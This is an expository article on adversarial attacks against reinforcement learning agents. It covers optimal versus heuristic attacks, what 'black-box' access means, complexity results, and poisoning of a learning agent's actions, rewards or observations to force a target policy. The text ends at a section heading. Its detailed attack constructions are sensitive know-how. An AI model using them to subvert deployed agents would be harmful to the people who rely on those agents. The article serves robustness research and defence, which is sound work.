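# Optimal and heuristic attacks on black-box agents: why the best attack is hard to find, and how simple rules are used and judged

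## Agents, attackers and what a black box hides

An adversarial attack on an artificial agent is deliberate interference with what the agent perceives or does, meant to make it fail or behave in a way that suits the attacker. Research on such attacks grew out of work on spam filters and image classifiers, and by 2017 researchers had extended it to agents that act step by step, such as game players. The optimal attack is the one that does the most damage to a given agent within a given limit on the interference. Most published attacks are heuristic, meaning that they follow a simple rule and are not guaranteed to be the best. Finding the optimal attack may take too much computing or require knowledge of the agent that an outsider lacks.

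### An agent in a small grid

Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward.

A robot starts in the lower left corner of a four-by-four grid of squares and has to reach an exit in the upper right. The *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are the moves up, down, left and right. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. An *episode* is one run, which ends at the exit or after ten moves. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot perceives into an action, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network.

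The *return* is the total reward of an episode, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The shortest route takes six moves, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the first move at $t = 0$, the return is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. If an attacker tricks the robot into stepping back and then forward again, the return drops to $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, but the robot still gets out. The failure rate is the share of episodes in which the agent does not complete its task. It does not change until the robot makes three such detours, which take it past the ten-move limit.

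The standard model of this situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, P, R, \gamma, \mu)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. On a slippery floor, for example, the action "right" might move the robot right with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1. $R$ gives the rewards, and $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return, $V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$.

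If the robot no longer knows which square it is in and has only a sensor that reports which of the four sides have a wall, the sixteen squares produce nine different readings: each corner has its own, the two middle squares along each edge share one, and the four inner squares all look alike. The problem is now a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of *observations* and, for each state, the probability of each observation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an agent should base its choices on the history of its observations, though many researchers simplify by using only the latest one. Memory helps the robot tell the inner squares apart, but it also means one false reading can mislead the robot for many steps.

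### Goal, reach and knowledge

An attacker's goal, like the agent's, can be written as a reward function. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $g(s, a, r)$. An attacker who only wants the victim to do badly uses $g = -r$. One who wants to steer the victim picks a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and gets a reward of 1 whenever the victim's action matches it. Some researchers score attacks by safety violations instead, because a robot can keep earning reward while it collides with things.

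Many attacks replace these goals with a simpler one. They try to shift the victim's next choice as far as possible from what it would otherwise have been, and ignore what follows. Such a shift may not harm the victim. In the grid, "up" and "right" both lie on a shortest route from the starting corner, so an attacker who flips one into the other completely changes the victim's choice without lengthening its route.

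An attacker's reach is what it can alter, which may be the state, the observation, the action or the reward. With a robot, for example, the attacker might move it, falsify its wall sensor, swap "up" for "down" on the way to the motors, or misreport the reward it has earned. An attack during training can corrupt what the victim learns. After deployment the policy is usually fixed, so the attacker can only exploit what the victim has already learned. Tampering with the reward then achieves little, since a victim that has stopped learning ignores it. The attacker's changes may also be restricted. McMahan and colleagues write $\mathcal{B}(o)$ for the set of false observations an attacker may substitute for a true observation $o$, for instance only those similar enough to escape notice. An attack budget may also cap the number of interventions, or the tampering rate, which is the share of the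 victim's inputs that the attacker alters.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the network's architecture but not its parameters.

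### How much a "black-box" attacker really gets

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complained that researchers used "black box" inconsistently, often for attacks that had partial access to the model's internals, and asked them to state exactly how much access they allowed. The complaint still holds. For example, *SEBA* (2025), an attack on agents that act from images, defines black-box access as being unable to observe gradients or internal parameters. This definition doesn't specify what access the attacker does have.

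Some attackers can query the victim by feeding it trial inputs, watching the outputs and refining the disturbance. According to Schott and colleagues, a single disturbance usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. An attacker can't run that many queries on a moving robot between two of its steps, so this kind of attack requires a copy of the victim or a victim that holds still. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found assumptions ranging from no interactive queries to unlimited queries.

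Other attackers have access to the victim's environment. They train a substitute agent on the same task, work out an attack using full access to the substitute, and hope that it also works on the victim. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "black-box" in this sense. Huang and colleagues did too in 2017, in one of the first attacks on reinforcement learning agents. According to a comparison in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019), both of Huang's black-box settings gave the attacker the training environment and the structure of the victim's network.

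Zhao and colleagues allowed their attacker only to watch. It recorded what the victim observed and did, then trained a model that predicted the victim's next moves with over 80 per cent accuracy in three games. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also ruled out queries, but gave the attacker twenty recorded episodes of safe behaviour and an environment matched to the task. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studied the most restricted attackers. One could read a team's observations but not its actions, and another could read nothing and only inject disturbances.

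An attack that needs thousands of queries and one that needs a few recordings pose different threats, even if both make the victim fail equally often. The "black-box" label also distorts comparisons. Suya and colleagues found papers that had tested older attacks under tighter restrictions than the new attacks they were compared with. When Suya and colleagues gave an older attack the same access as the new one, the claimed improvement could vanish.

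### The best attack, and its two halves

With a goal, a reach and a fixed victim policy $\pi$, the optimal attack has an exact definition. An attack policy $\nu$ is a rule that looks at the current situation and decides how to interfere. McMahan and colleagues define the optimal one as

$$\nu^* \in \arg\max_{\nu \in N} J(\nu), \qquad J(\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[g_0 + \gamma g_1 + \gamma^2 g_2 + \dots\right].$$

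Here $g_t$ is the attacker's reward at step $t$ when $\nu$ interferes with a victim that follows $\pi$. The set $N$ contains the attack policies that the limits allow, and the expectation averages over the randomness in the environment, the victim and the attack. The optimal attack is the permitted policy with the highest expected reward over the whole run.

At each step of such an attack, the attacker decides whether to interfere and, if so, what false information to substitute. Heuristic attacks usually simplify one or both decisions. A ranking rule orders the possible targets of tampering and picks the first. A timing rule determines when to interfere. A learned attacker, trained against the victim with reinforcement learning, can make both decisions together.

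The best moment to attack and the best false reading to use depend on each other. For example, a false wall reading might send the robot into a corner from one square and change nothing on the next. Choosing the moment and the reading separately makes the search far smaller but may miss the best combination. In a ten-move episode with three false readings allowed, the attacker has 120 ways to choose the moments and eight false readings to choose from at each, which makes 61,440 plans. With a hundred moves and ten false readings, there are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ plans, not counting those that react to what the victim does.

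A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. The number of routes through a grid also rises very fast as the grid grows, but route planners find the shortest one quickly because they build it up from shorter pieces instead of listing every route. Whether an attacker has a similar shortcut is a question for complexity theory.

### Computing time and trials

Complexity theorists ask how the time to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that time stays below some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^3$. Doubling the input multiplies that limit by a constant, which is eight for $n^3$. A search that takes $2^n$ steps takes twice as long with each item added.

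NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to quickly translate every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. For example, *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a nearly optimal policy, with an allowed error of 0.05 or less, for one class of reinforcement learning problems.

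Nearly every such theorem includes that last clause. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most complexity theorists think this is false, but nobody has yet proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the field has long seen this analogue as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

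NP-hardness is also a worst-case property. It rules out a method that is fast and correct on every instance in a family, but most instances, or the one victim an attacker cares about, may still be easy.

Besides computing time, an attacker who does not know the victim needs trials to learn about it. Theorists call the number of trials needed the sample complexity. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits Zhang and colleagues with the rate for an ordinary learner in a small MDP, which needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Here $S$ and $A$ are now the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is the length of an episode. Under this formula, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of episodes. For the sixteen-square grid, with four actions, ten moves and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it gives 6.4 million episodes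 before constants and logarithmic factors. This too is a worst-case figure, and so simple a grid would need far fewer.

A problem that needs relatively few trials can still be computationally hard. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane and Lovett, 2022) studied a class of problems in which a polynomial number of queries yields enough information to find a good policy, yet no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can find one unless NP = RP, which is about as implausible as P = NP. A black box hides the victim's workings, so an attacker needs more trials. But if finding the best attack is NP-hard even with a full description of the victim and environment, opening the box does not remove that difficulty.

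### Why defenders care

Testers usually measure an agent's robustness by attacking it and reporting how well it held up, so the result depends on the attack. If the test attack makes the agent fail in 20 per cent of episodes, the optimal attack with the same goal, reach and budget makes it fail in at least 20 per cent, and possibly in all of them. The measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on the true robustness, and the test alone can't show how far below that bound the true value lies. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and later failed against stronger ones.

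The gap can be wide. Zhao and colleagues found that the disturbances they and earlier researchers had crafted lowered game scores only marginally more than random noise did. An agent that withstands such an attack has shown little more than that it tolerates noise.

Giving the test attacker more knowledge also does not guarantee that it finds the best attack. Fan and colleagues compared attacks on five simulated control tasks at three budgets each. Their attack, built from recordings, beat every rival with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also beat white-box attacks, which could consult the victim's internal estimates of reward and safety cost. An attacker with that extra access could have ignored it and used the recording-based method, so the white-box attacks in those seven conditions cannot have been the best available.

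The same weakness affects training. Schott and colleagues describe adversarial training as a nested problem, in which the defender looks for the policy that performs best against its own worst-case attack. Finding that attack exactly is infeasible in most realistic applications, so developers use a heuristic or learned attacker instead, and the agent trains against whatever attacks it finds.

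## When the best attack can be computed

McMahan and colleagues proved that finding the optimal attack on a fixed victim amounts to solving another MDP, in which the attacker makes the decisions. Standard methods solve it in time polynomial in the size of the environment. The result covers tampering with any combination of the state, observation, action and reward. Anyone who claims that optimal attacks are intractable therefore has to explain which of the result's assumptions fails.

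The proof treats a victim whose policy never changes as part of the environment. Given the false reading $o^\dagger$, the victim takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid o^\dagger)$, just as a slippery floor moves the robot right with probability 0.9. The victim's responses are then part of how the environment behaves, so the attacker can plan without having to outguess an opponent.

### Four moments in each step

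McMahan and colleagues divide each time step into four moments at which the attacker can intervene. A dagger marks the value the attacker supplies, which may be the true value if the attacker prefers to do nothing.

| Moment | What the attacker's state contains | What it may substitute | What chance then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s$ | a state $s^\dagger$ | the observation $o$, given $s^\dagger$ |
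| 2 | $(s, o)$ | an observation $o^\dagger$ | the victim's action $a$, with probability $\pi(a \mid o^\dagger)$ |
| 3 | $(s, o, a)$ | an action $a^\dagger$ | the reward $r$, given $s$ and $a^\dagger$ |
| 4 | $(s, o, a, r)$ | a reward $r^\dagger$ | the next state $s'$, with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ |

From the second row on, the attacker's state includes its earlier substitutions. For example, if it has moved the robot, $s$ is the square where it put the robot. The states of the attacker's MDP are all the possible entries in the table's second column, from a square alone to a square combined with a reading, an action and a reward. The attacker needs the longer entries because its best move late in a step depends on what happened earlier in that step. Once the next state arrives, the attacker no longer needs this information. For the sixteen-square grid, with nine wall readings, four actions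 and two rewards, there are at most 16 + 144 + 576 + 1,152 = 1,888 states, or 18,880 if the attacker also keeps count of the ten moves.

The attacker collects its own reward $g$ only at the fourth moment and gets 0 at the other three. Discounting by $\gamma$ at every moment would shrink later rewards four times too fast, so McMahan and colleagues use $\gamma^{1/4}$, which multiplies up to $\gamma$ over a full step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the new factor is about 0.974. (Each reward also arrives three moments late, but this scales every attack's total by the same constant and doesn't change which attack is best.)

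An MDP of this kind always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the best attack needs no randomness or memory of earlier steps. Standard planning methods find it in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker doesn't change them. An attacker who can reach only the sensor can be modeled by requiring it to leave the true value unchanged at the other three moments.

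McMahan and colleagues computed such attacks for a robot in a ten-by-ten grid with pools of lava. The robot had 20 moves, earned 1 point for each move that ended in the goal square, and lost 20 for entering lava. Without interference it scored 3. The attacker could act only in two opposite corner regions. The optimal attack on the robot's perceived position lowered the score to −100, and the optimal attack on its actions lowered it to −160. Physically moving the robot lowered the score only to 0, even though it looks like the strongest of the three attacks, because the robot walked straight out of the lava again.

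The division into four moments also helps in environments with too many states to list. In a *linear MDP*, a fixed number of features describes each pair of state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features, so algorithms can work with the features instead of the individual states. McMahan and colleagues proved that if the environment and the victim's policy are both linear, so is the attacker's MDP, and it needs at most one more feature than whichever of the two has more. A formulation with a single decision per step loses this linearity because it multiplies the victim's action probabilities by the environment's transition probabilities.

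### One false state per step

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had earlier used such a single-decision formulation for attacks on what the victim perceives. Their attacker sees the true state $s$ and shows the victim a false state $\bar{s}$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The world then moves to $s'$ with probability

$$\bar{P}(s' \mid s, \bar{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

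The victim chooses its action based on the false state, but the next true state depends on that action and the current true state. A white-box attacker knows $\pi$ and $P$, so it can write down this MDP and solve it by planning. Russo and Proutiere's black-box attacker knows neither, so it uses reinforcement learning, trying out false states on the victim and observing the true state and its own reward.

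The best attack is hard to compute because the attacker may have almost as many false states to choose from as there are states. Russo and Proutiere call the problem intractable beyond toy examples. For larger problems, they trained a neural network to choose the false state, or cut the state down to a few features. In the video game Pong, they replaced an image of 84 by 84 pixels with four numbers giving the positions of the ball and the two bats. They call the resulting attacks "optimal", and these outperformed the heuristic attacks they tested, but training a neural network on the right objective does not guarantee that it reaches the optimum.

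Russo and Proutiere also proved a ceiling on the damage that holds for every attack of this type, including an optimal one that nobody can compute. Let $\alpha$ be the largest change that a permitted false state can make to the victim's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The victim's value then falls by at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(R_{\max} + \gamma V_{\max}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest expected reward and $V_{\max}$ the victim's highest value without interference. For a robot that sees which square of the grid it is in, both are at most 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss is at most $38\alpha$. If false states shift its action probabilities by no more than 0.01, no attack can cost it more than 0.38. But the robot's return never exceeds 1, so the ceiling is empty once $\alpha$ passes about 0.026. A deterministic victim that changes its action in response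 to even one permitted false state has $\alpha = 1$. The ceiling is thus informative only for victims whose behaviour varies smoothly with what they see.

### Why counting schedules misleads

A limit on the number of interventions might seem to make the problem hard again. An attacker who may tamper at five steps out of 500 can place the five in

$$\binom{500}{5} = 255{,}244{,}687{,}600$$

ways, or about $2.55 \times 10^{11}$, even before it chooses what to substitute.

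Now suppose that the world has 200 states and that the victim has a small memory with five possible contents. Let $W_t(s, m, b)$ be the most that the attacker can still expect to gain from step $t$ onwards when the world is in state $s$, the victim's memory holds $m$ and $b$ interventions remain. Leaving out discounting, and assuming that the state fixes the true reading $o$,

$$W_t(s,m,b) = \max\Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[g_t + W_{t+1}(s',m',b) \mid o\big],\; \max_{o^\dagger \in \mathcal{B}(o)} \mathbb{E}\big[g_t + W_{t+1}(s',m',b-1) \mid o^\dagger\big] \Big\}.$$

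The left-hand option lets the true reading through, and the right-hand option uses the best false one, which is possible only while $b$ is above zero. The attacker fills in a table of these values, working backwards from the last step. The remaining budget can take six values, from zero to five, so the table has 200 × 5 × 6 × 500 = 3 million entries, which a laptop can fill in within minutes.

The table is much smaller than the list of schedules because different schedules can lead to the same situation. If two attackers have each used two interventions at different times, but reach the same step with the same world state and the same contents in the victim's memory, they face the same future, so one entry covers both.

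The example combines two published results. McMahan and colleagues handle a victim with a finite memory by adding the memory's contents to the attacker's state. The attacker knows what the victim has been shown, so it can track these contents if it also knows how the victim updates its memory. This works well only for small memories. If the robot in the grid bases its actions on its last five wall readings, its memory has 9⁵ = 59,049 possible contents, and with ten readings it has about 3.5 billion.

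The budget comes from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023), which studies decision-makers that must stay within a budget at every point, such as a car that can't run on fuel it expects to have later. The paper shows that adding the running total of costs to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. If every intervention costs one unit, this adds very few states. If interventions have different costs, the number of possible totals can become huge, and a budget written with twelve digits may need hundreds of billions of levels. McMahan and Zhu proved that the problem with arbitrary whole-number costs is NP-complete, even with a single state and two actions. A decision-maker that may overspend slightly can often avoid this difficulty, because rounding the costs greatly reduces the number of possible totals.

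In *Harvest and Jam*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out an attack whose energy budget refills. The attacker jams the wireless links over which sensors report to a central estimator, and recharges its battery from its surroundings, for example with solar power. Its state consists of the battery level, the incoming energy, the quality of each link and the time since each sensor last got a report through. That time can grow without limit, so the set of states is infinite and the standard theorems don't apply directly. The researchers still proved that a deterministic optimal policy exists, and gave algorithms that converge to it even when the jammer doesn't know in advance how the links will vary.

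### What the attacker has to see

All these attackers see the true state at every step, including Russo and Proutiere's "black-box" one. An attacker who sees only the victim's inputs and outputs may not know the state. In the grid, for example, the wall reading is the same in all four inner squares. An attacker who knows the starting corner can still work out the robot's square from its moves, but on a slippery floor it can't be sure, so its problem becomes a POMDP. Zhong and colleagues make the same point about a jammer with limited information, and add that a POMDP takes far more computation because the attacker must track the probability of every state the system might be in.

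Polynomial time can also be too long in practice, because the polynomial is in the number of states. Sutton and Barto point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this number often grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, which Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. An image of 84 by 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey can take $256^{7056}$ values, a number with almost 17,000 digits. The theorem still applies to a problem of that size, but no attacker can fill in a table with an entry for every state.

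An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the victim has to learn from trials. McMahan and colleagues state that a polynomial number of samples is enough, but the result they cite is for a learner with a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. An attacker without such a simulator has to interfere with one episode after another, against a victim that keeps the same policy throughout. By the worst-case rate that Steier credits to Zhang and colleagues, learning to attack the robot is about as hard as learning to control it. With sixteen squares, nine readings, ten moves and an allowed error of 0.1, the rate gives 14.4 million episodes for an attacker who can only falsify the robot's wall readings and 6.4 million for the robot itself, ignoring constant factors.

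Developers who want to train against the worst-case attacker face this difficulty too. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the best attack on a fixed policy's actions as the solution of another MDP, but describes learning it as quite resource-intensive, or impossible in some applications. Its method estimates how well the policy would do against that attack without training an attacker. Finding the best defence is harder still, and McMahan and colleagues proved that computing even a nearly optimal one is NP-hard in general.

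### Victims that are still learning

A victim that is still learning changes its policy with everything it experiences, including what the attacker has falsified. In principle, the attacker could add the learner's internal records to the state. But a learner that only counts how often it has tried each of the 64 pairs of square and move in the grid, up to a thousand times each, has about $10^{192}$ possible records. Theorists have mostly settled for attacks that make the learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choosing with a provably small amount of tampering, without showing that the amount is the smallest possible.

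Their proofs rely on the victim being a good learner. A learner's *regret* is the total reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start. Good learners have sublinear regret, meaning their average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If the attacker can make its target policy $\pi^\dagger$ look like the best one, a good learner will find it and keep following it.

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker who sits between the victim and the environment, sees the states, actions and rewards, and can replace the victim's actions. The paper measures an attack by the number of actions it replaces and by its loss, which is the number of steps at which the victim chooses something other than the target action. The obvious attack swaps the target action and the truly best action whenever the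 victim picks either. This makes the target look best, but once the victim has learned to choose it, the attacker has to intervene at nearly every step, and the victim keeps collecting the highest possible reward.

Liu and Lai's attack changes nothing when the victim picks the target action. When the victim picks any other action, the attacker replaces it with the target action with probability $1 - 1/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and with what seems to be the worst action with probability $1/H$. To the victim, straying from the target usually gives the same result as following it, and occasionally a worse one. The attacker doesn't know at first which action is worst, so it picks the one whose value could plausibly be lowest given what it has seen. This makes it test unfamiliar actions before it settles on one. Because it substitutes the worst action with probability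 only $1/H$, many episodes still run as they would under the target policy, and the attacker needs those episodes to estimate how good each action is.

With probability at least $1 - 4p$, the cost is no larger than the loss, and the loss is at most

$$\frac{H\left(\rho + 2H^2\sqrt{\rho \log(1/p)}\right)}{\Delta} + \frac{307\, S A H^4 \log(2SAT/p)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ bounds the victim's regret over $T$ steps, measured against a best policy that may change between episodes as the attack changes. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. $\Delta$ is the victim's smallest loss, across all states, from taking the worst action once and then following the target policy. The left-hand term reflects how slowly the victim learns, and the right-hand term comes from having to find the worst actions. Liu and Lai proved that the cost grows only with the logarithm of $T$ against UCB-H, a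 standard learning algorithm.

A bound that grows slowly can still be very large. Liu and Lai tested the attack with ten states and five actions over a billion ten-step episodes, or ten billion steps. The average rewards lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so $\Delta$ was at most 0.6. For any value of $p$, the right-hand term alone is then more than 12 billion, which exceeds the number of steps in the run. The bound therefore gives no useful limit in this test, although the measured cost grew logarithmically and stayed close to that of a comparable white-box attack.

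Liu and Lai say the optimal attack is challenging to find, and they don't look for it. They also don't prove a lower limit on how much interference an attack needs, so an attack that needs much less may exist. Their guarantee requires an environment small enough that its states and actions can be listed, and a target policy that always does better than the worst available action.

In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) extended the approach to several agents that learn together, each for its own reward. In this setting, an attack can fail if it changes only the agents' actions, or only their rewards while keeping the false rewards within the normal range. For each restriction, Liu and Lai constructed a game and a target policy that the attacker can't impose at sublinear cost using a rule based on the current state, even with full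 knowledge of the game. Such attacks fail because following the target may give some agent its worst outcome, and the attacker can't keep its cost sublinear if it keeps interfering with agents that already follow the target.

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can wait until an agent strays from the target action, then replace its action with the target action and its reward with zero. Straying then earns nothing and has no effect on what happens next, so each agent does best by following the target. With $m$ agents whose regret is at most $\rho$, the expected cost is at most $2m\rho / R_{\min}$, where $R_{\min}$ is the smallest expected reward for following the target and must be positive.

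This attacker knows its target policy but nothing about the environment or the agents' algorithms. Liu and Lai call it grey-box, although it sees none of the agents' internals. Their black-box attacker also doesn't know which policy would serve it best. For the first $K^{2/3}$ of $K$ episodes, it replaces the agents' actions with its own experiments and gives every agent a reward of 1 at each step. Afterwards it imposes the best policy it has found. Against one particular algorithm, V-learning, both the cost and the loss grow no faster than $K^{2/3}$. In a run of a million episodes, the attacker would control everything the agents do for about 10,000 episodes, which would be hard to miss in practice even though the theorem's measure of cost is low.

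In some environments, small changes to the rewards cannot control even a learner with no defences. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this in linear MDPs. The test is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. It looks for false rewards that equal the true ones wherever the learner follows the target policy. Within a limit on their size, these rewards must also make the target action better than every alternative, by as wide a margin as possible, in each state that the target policy visits. If the widest margin is above zero, an attacker can impose the target policy with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$. Otherwise, the total change needed for any successful attack on a standard learner grows in proportion to $T$.

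Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, with 100 vulnerable and 100 robust cases for each task. The attack brought the victim to the target policy in 97 to 100 per cent of the cases classed as vulnerable, and failed to do so in 88 to 93 per cent of those classed as robust. However, the approximation procedure gave different results each time, so the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. A "robust" result for an approximation therefore does not guarantee that the task itself is robust.

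They also designed a black-box version whose attack cost grows as $T^{3/4}$, under several conditions on the learner and on how thoroughly it explores. If this version reports that an environment can't be attacked, that means only that its own construction failed, and another attack might work.

In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) proved a guarantee about an attack's damage rather than its cost. A victim that knows how its training data were distorted may be able to reverse the distortion, so their attacker picks one at random before training begins, for instance by shuffling the state labels. If the victim could be in either of two equally likely worlds and its training data look the same in both, it will guess wrong half the time, even if it knows exactly how the attacker made the random choice. If every policy other than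 the right one loses at least $\varepsilon$, the victim's average loss is at least $\varepsilon/2$. No defence can avoid this as long as the victim learns only from the corrupted data. But Lu and colleagues choose the distortion that lets the least information through, which need not be the one that does the most damage for the same budget.

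## Where computing the best attack becomes hard

Papers that propose a heuristic attack often justify it by calling the optimal attack intractable, which can mean several things. The problem may be computation, when the attacker knows everything about the victim but still has no fast way to work out the best attack. It may be information, when the attacker has unlimited computing power but too few trials to learn how the victim behaves. Or it may be scale, when the environment has more states than any computer can list.

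The polynomial-time method for attacking a fixed victim avoids all three, because its attacker sees the true state and the environment is small enough to list. Each result below drops or changes one of those conditions.

### Attacking through another agent

Some attackers can't alter the victim's sensors or rewards but control another agent in the same environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies such an attacker during the victim's training. The victim learns the policy that earns the most reward given how the other agent, its peer, behaves. The attacker tries to make the victim learn a particular target policy while changing the peer's usual behaviour as little as possible.

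In their one-move example, the peer chooses between $a$ and $b$. The victim can also choose, earning 1 if it matches the peer and 0 if it doesn't, or it can do nothing and earn a fixed reward $r$ between 0 and 1. The attacker wants it to do nothing. If the peer picks $a$ with probability $q$, the victim earns $q$ on average by choosing $a$ and $1-q$ by choosing $b$, and the larger of these is never below 0.5. So with $r = 0.4$, no behaviour of the peer makes doing nothing the best choice. With $r = 0.6$ the attack works, but only if the peer chooses partly at random. An attacker who could change the rewards directly would only need to raise $r$ above 1.

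Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard, even with a complete description of the environment. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The proof turns the list into an environment that works as follows:

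1. Chance picks one of the clauses.
2. The peer picks one of the three terms in that clause.
3. If the peer picked a plain variable such as $x_1$, the victim can stop and collect a reward worth 1, or continue. The target policy is to continue. If the peer picked a negated variable such as "not $x_1$", the victim can stop and collect 0, or continue. Here the target policy is to stop.
4. If the victim continues, the peer decides whether $x_1$ pays slightly more than 1 or slightly less than 0.

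The victim will continue after "$x_1$" only if $x_1$ yields more than 1, and it will stop after "not $x_1$" only if $x_1$ yields less than 0. These conditions can't both hold, so the peer can never pick $x_1$ in one clause and "not $x_1$" in another. It has to pick a literal in every clause, so its picks give an assignment that satisfies them all. The attack is therefore possible exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution. With $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the environment has only $3n + m + 2$ states, so the translation is quick, and a fast test for attacks would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

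The best attack is hard to compute because the peer's behaviour affects both what the victim earns in each state and how often the victim gets there, and the conditions for a successful attack multiply these two effects. If the peer can't influence where the victim goes, and the victim visits every state, the conditions become linear, and standard software can find the best attack efficiently.

### Settling for any of several policies

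An attacker that can set the rewards directly doesn't have this problem. It can always force a chosen target policy if the rewards can be any size. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm for doing so at a cost provably close to the lowest possible. The calculation becomes hard when the attacker would accept any policy from a large set.

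Banihashem and colleagues considered a well-meaning designer who wants an agent to avoid forbidden actions while changing its rewards as little as possible. An attacker who wants a victim to drop certain precautions, and doesn't care what the victim does instead, faces the same calculation. If two actions are acceptable in each of 100 states, there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, acceptable policies. The attacker can estimate how much it would have to change the rewards to force any one of them, but it doesn't know which requires the smallest change.

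The paper measures cost by the Euclidean distance between the old rewards and the new ones. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose lowest cost is at most $\xi$ from problems whose lowest cost is more than

$$\xi \cdot \sqrt{(|S| \cdot |A|)^{1-p}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within that factor of the lowest. With 10,000 pairs of state and action and $p = 0.1$, the factor is about 63.

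The proof uses a puzzle called exact cover. Given $3k$ items and a collection of three-item sets, the task is to decide whether some $k$ of the sets contain every item exactly once. With six items and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the answer is yes, because {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} together contain each item once. Banihashem and colleagues build an environment with a state for each item and each set. In an item's state, the agent can take a forbidden action or move to any set that contains the item. The forbidden action stays attractive until at least one of those sets carries an extra reward of about 1, so the designer has to reward enough sets to cover every item.

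One more state stops the designer from rewarding every set. In that state, the forbidden action leads to a random set, and it becomes too attractive once the extra rewards total more than $k$. Since $k$ sets of three can cover $3k$ items only if they don't overlap, the designer can succeed by adding 1 to each of $k$ rewards, at a cost of $\sqrt{k}$, exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If it has no solution, the designer has to adjust rewards elsewhere in the environment. The construction contains a great many copies of the states where this would help, so the designer has to repeat the adjustment in every copy, which raises the cost by the factor in the theorem.

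This difficulty also disappears if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. The designer can then treat each state separately, and Banihashem and colleagues give a formula for the best rewards.

### One false image

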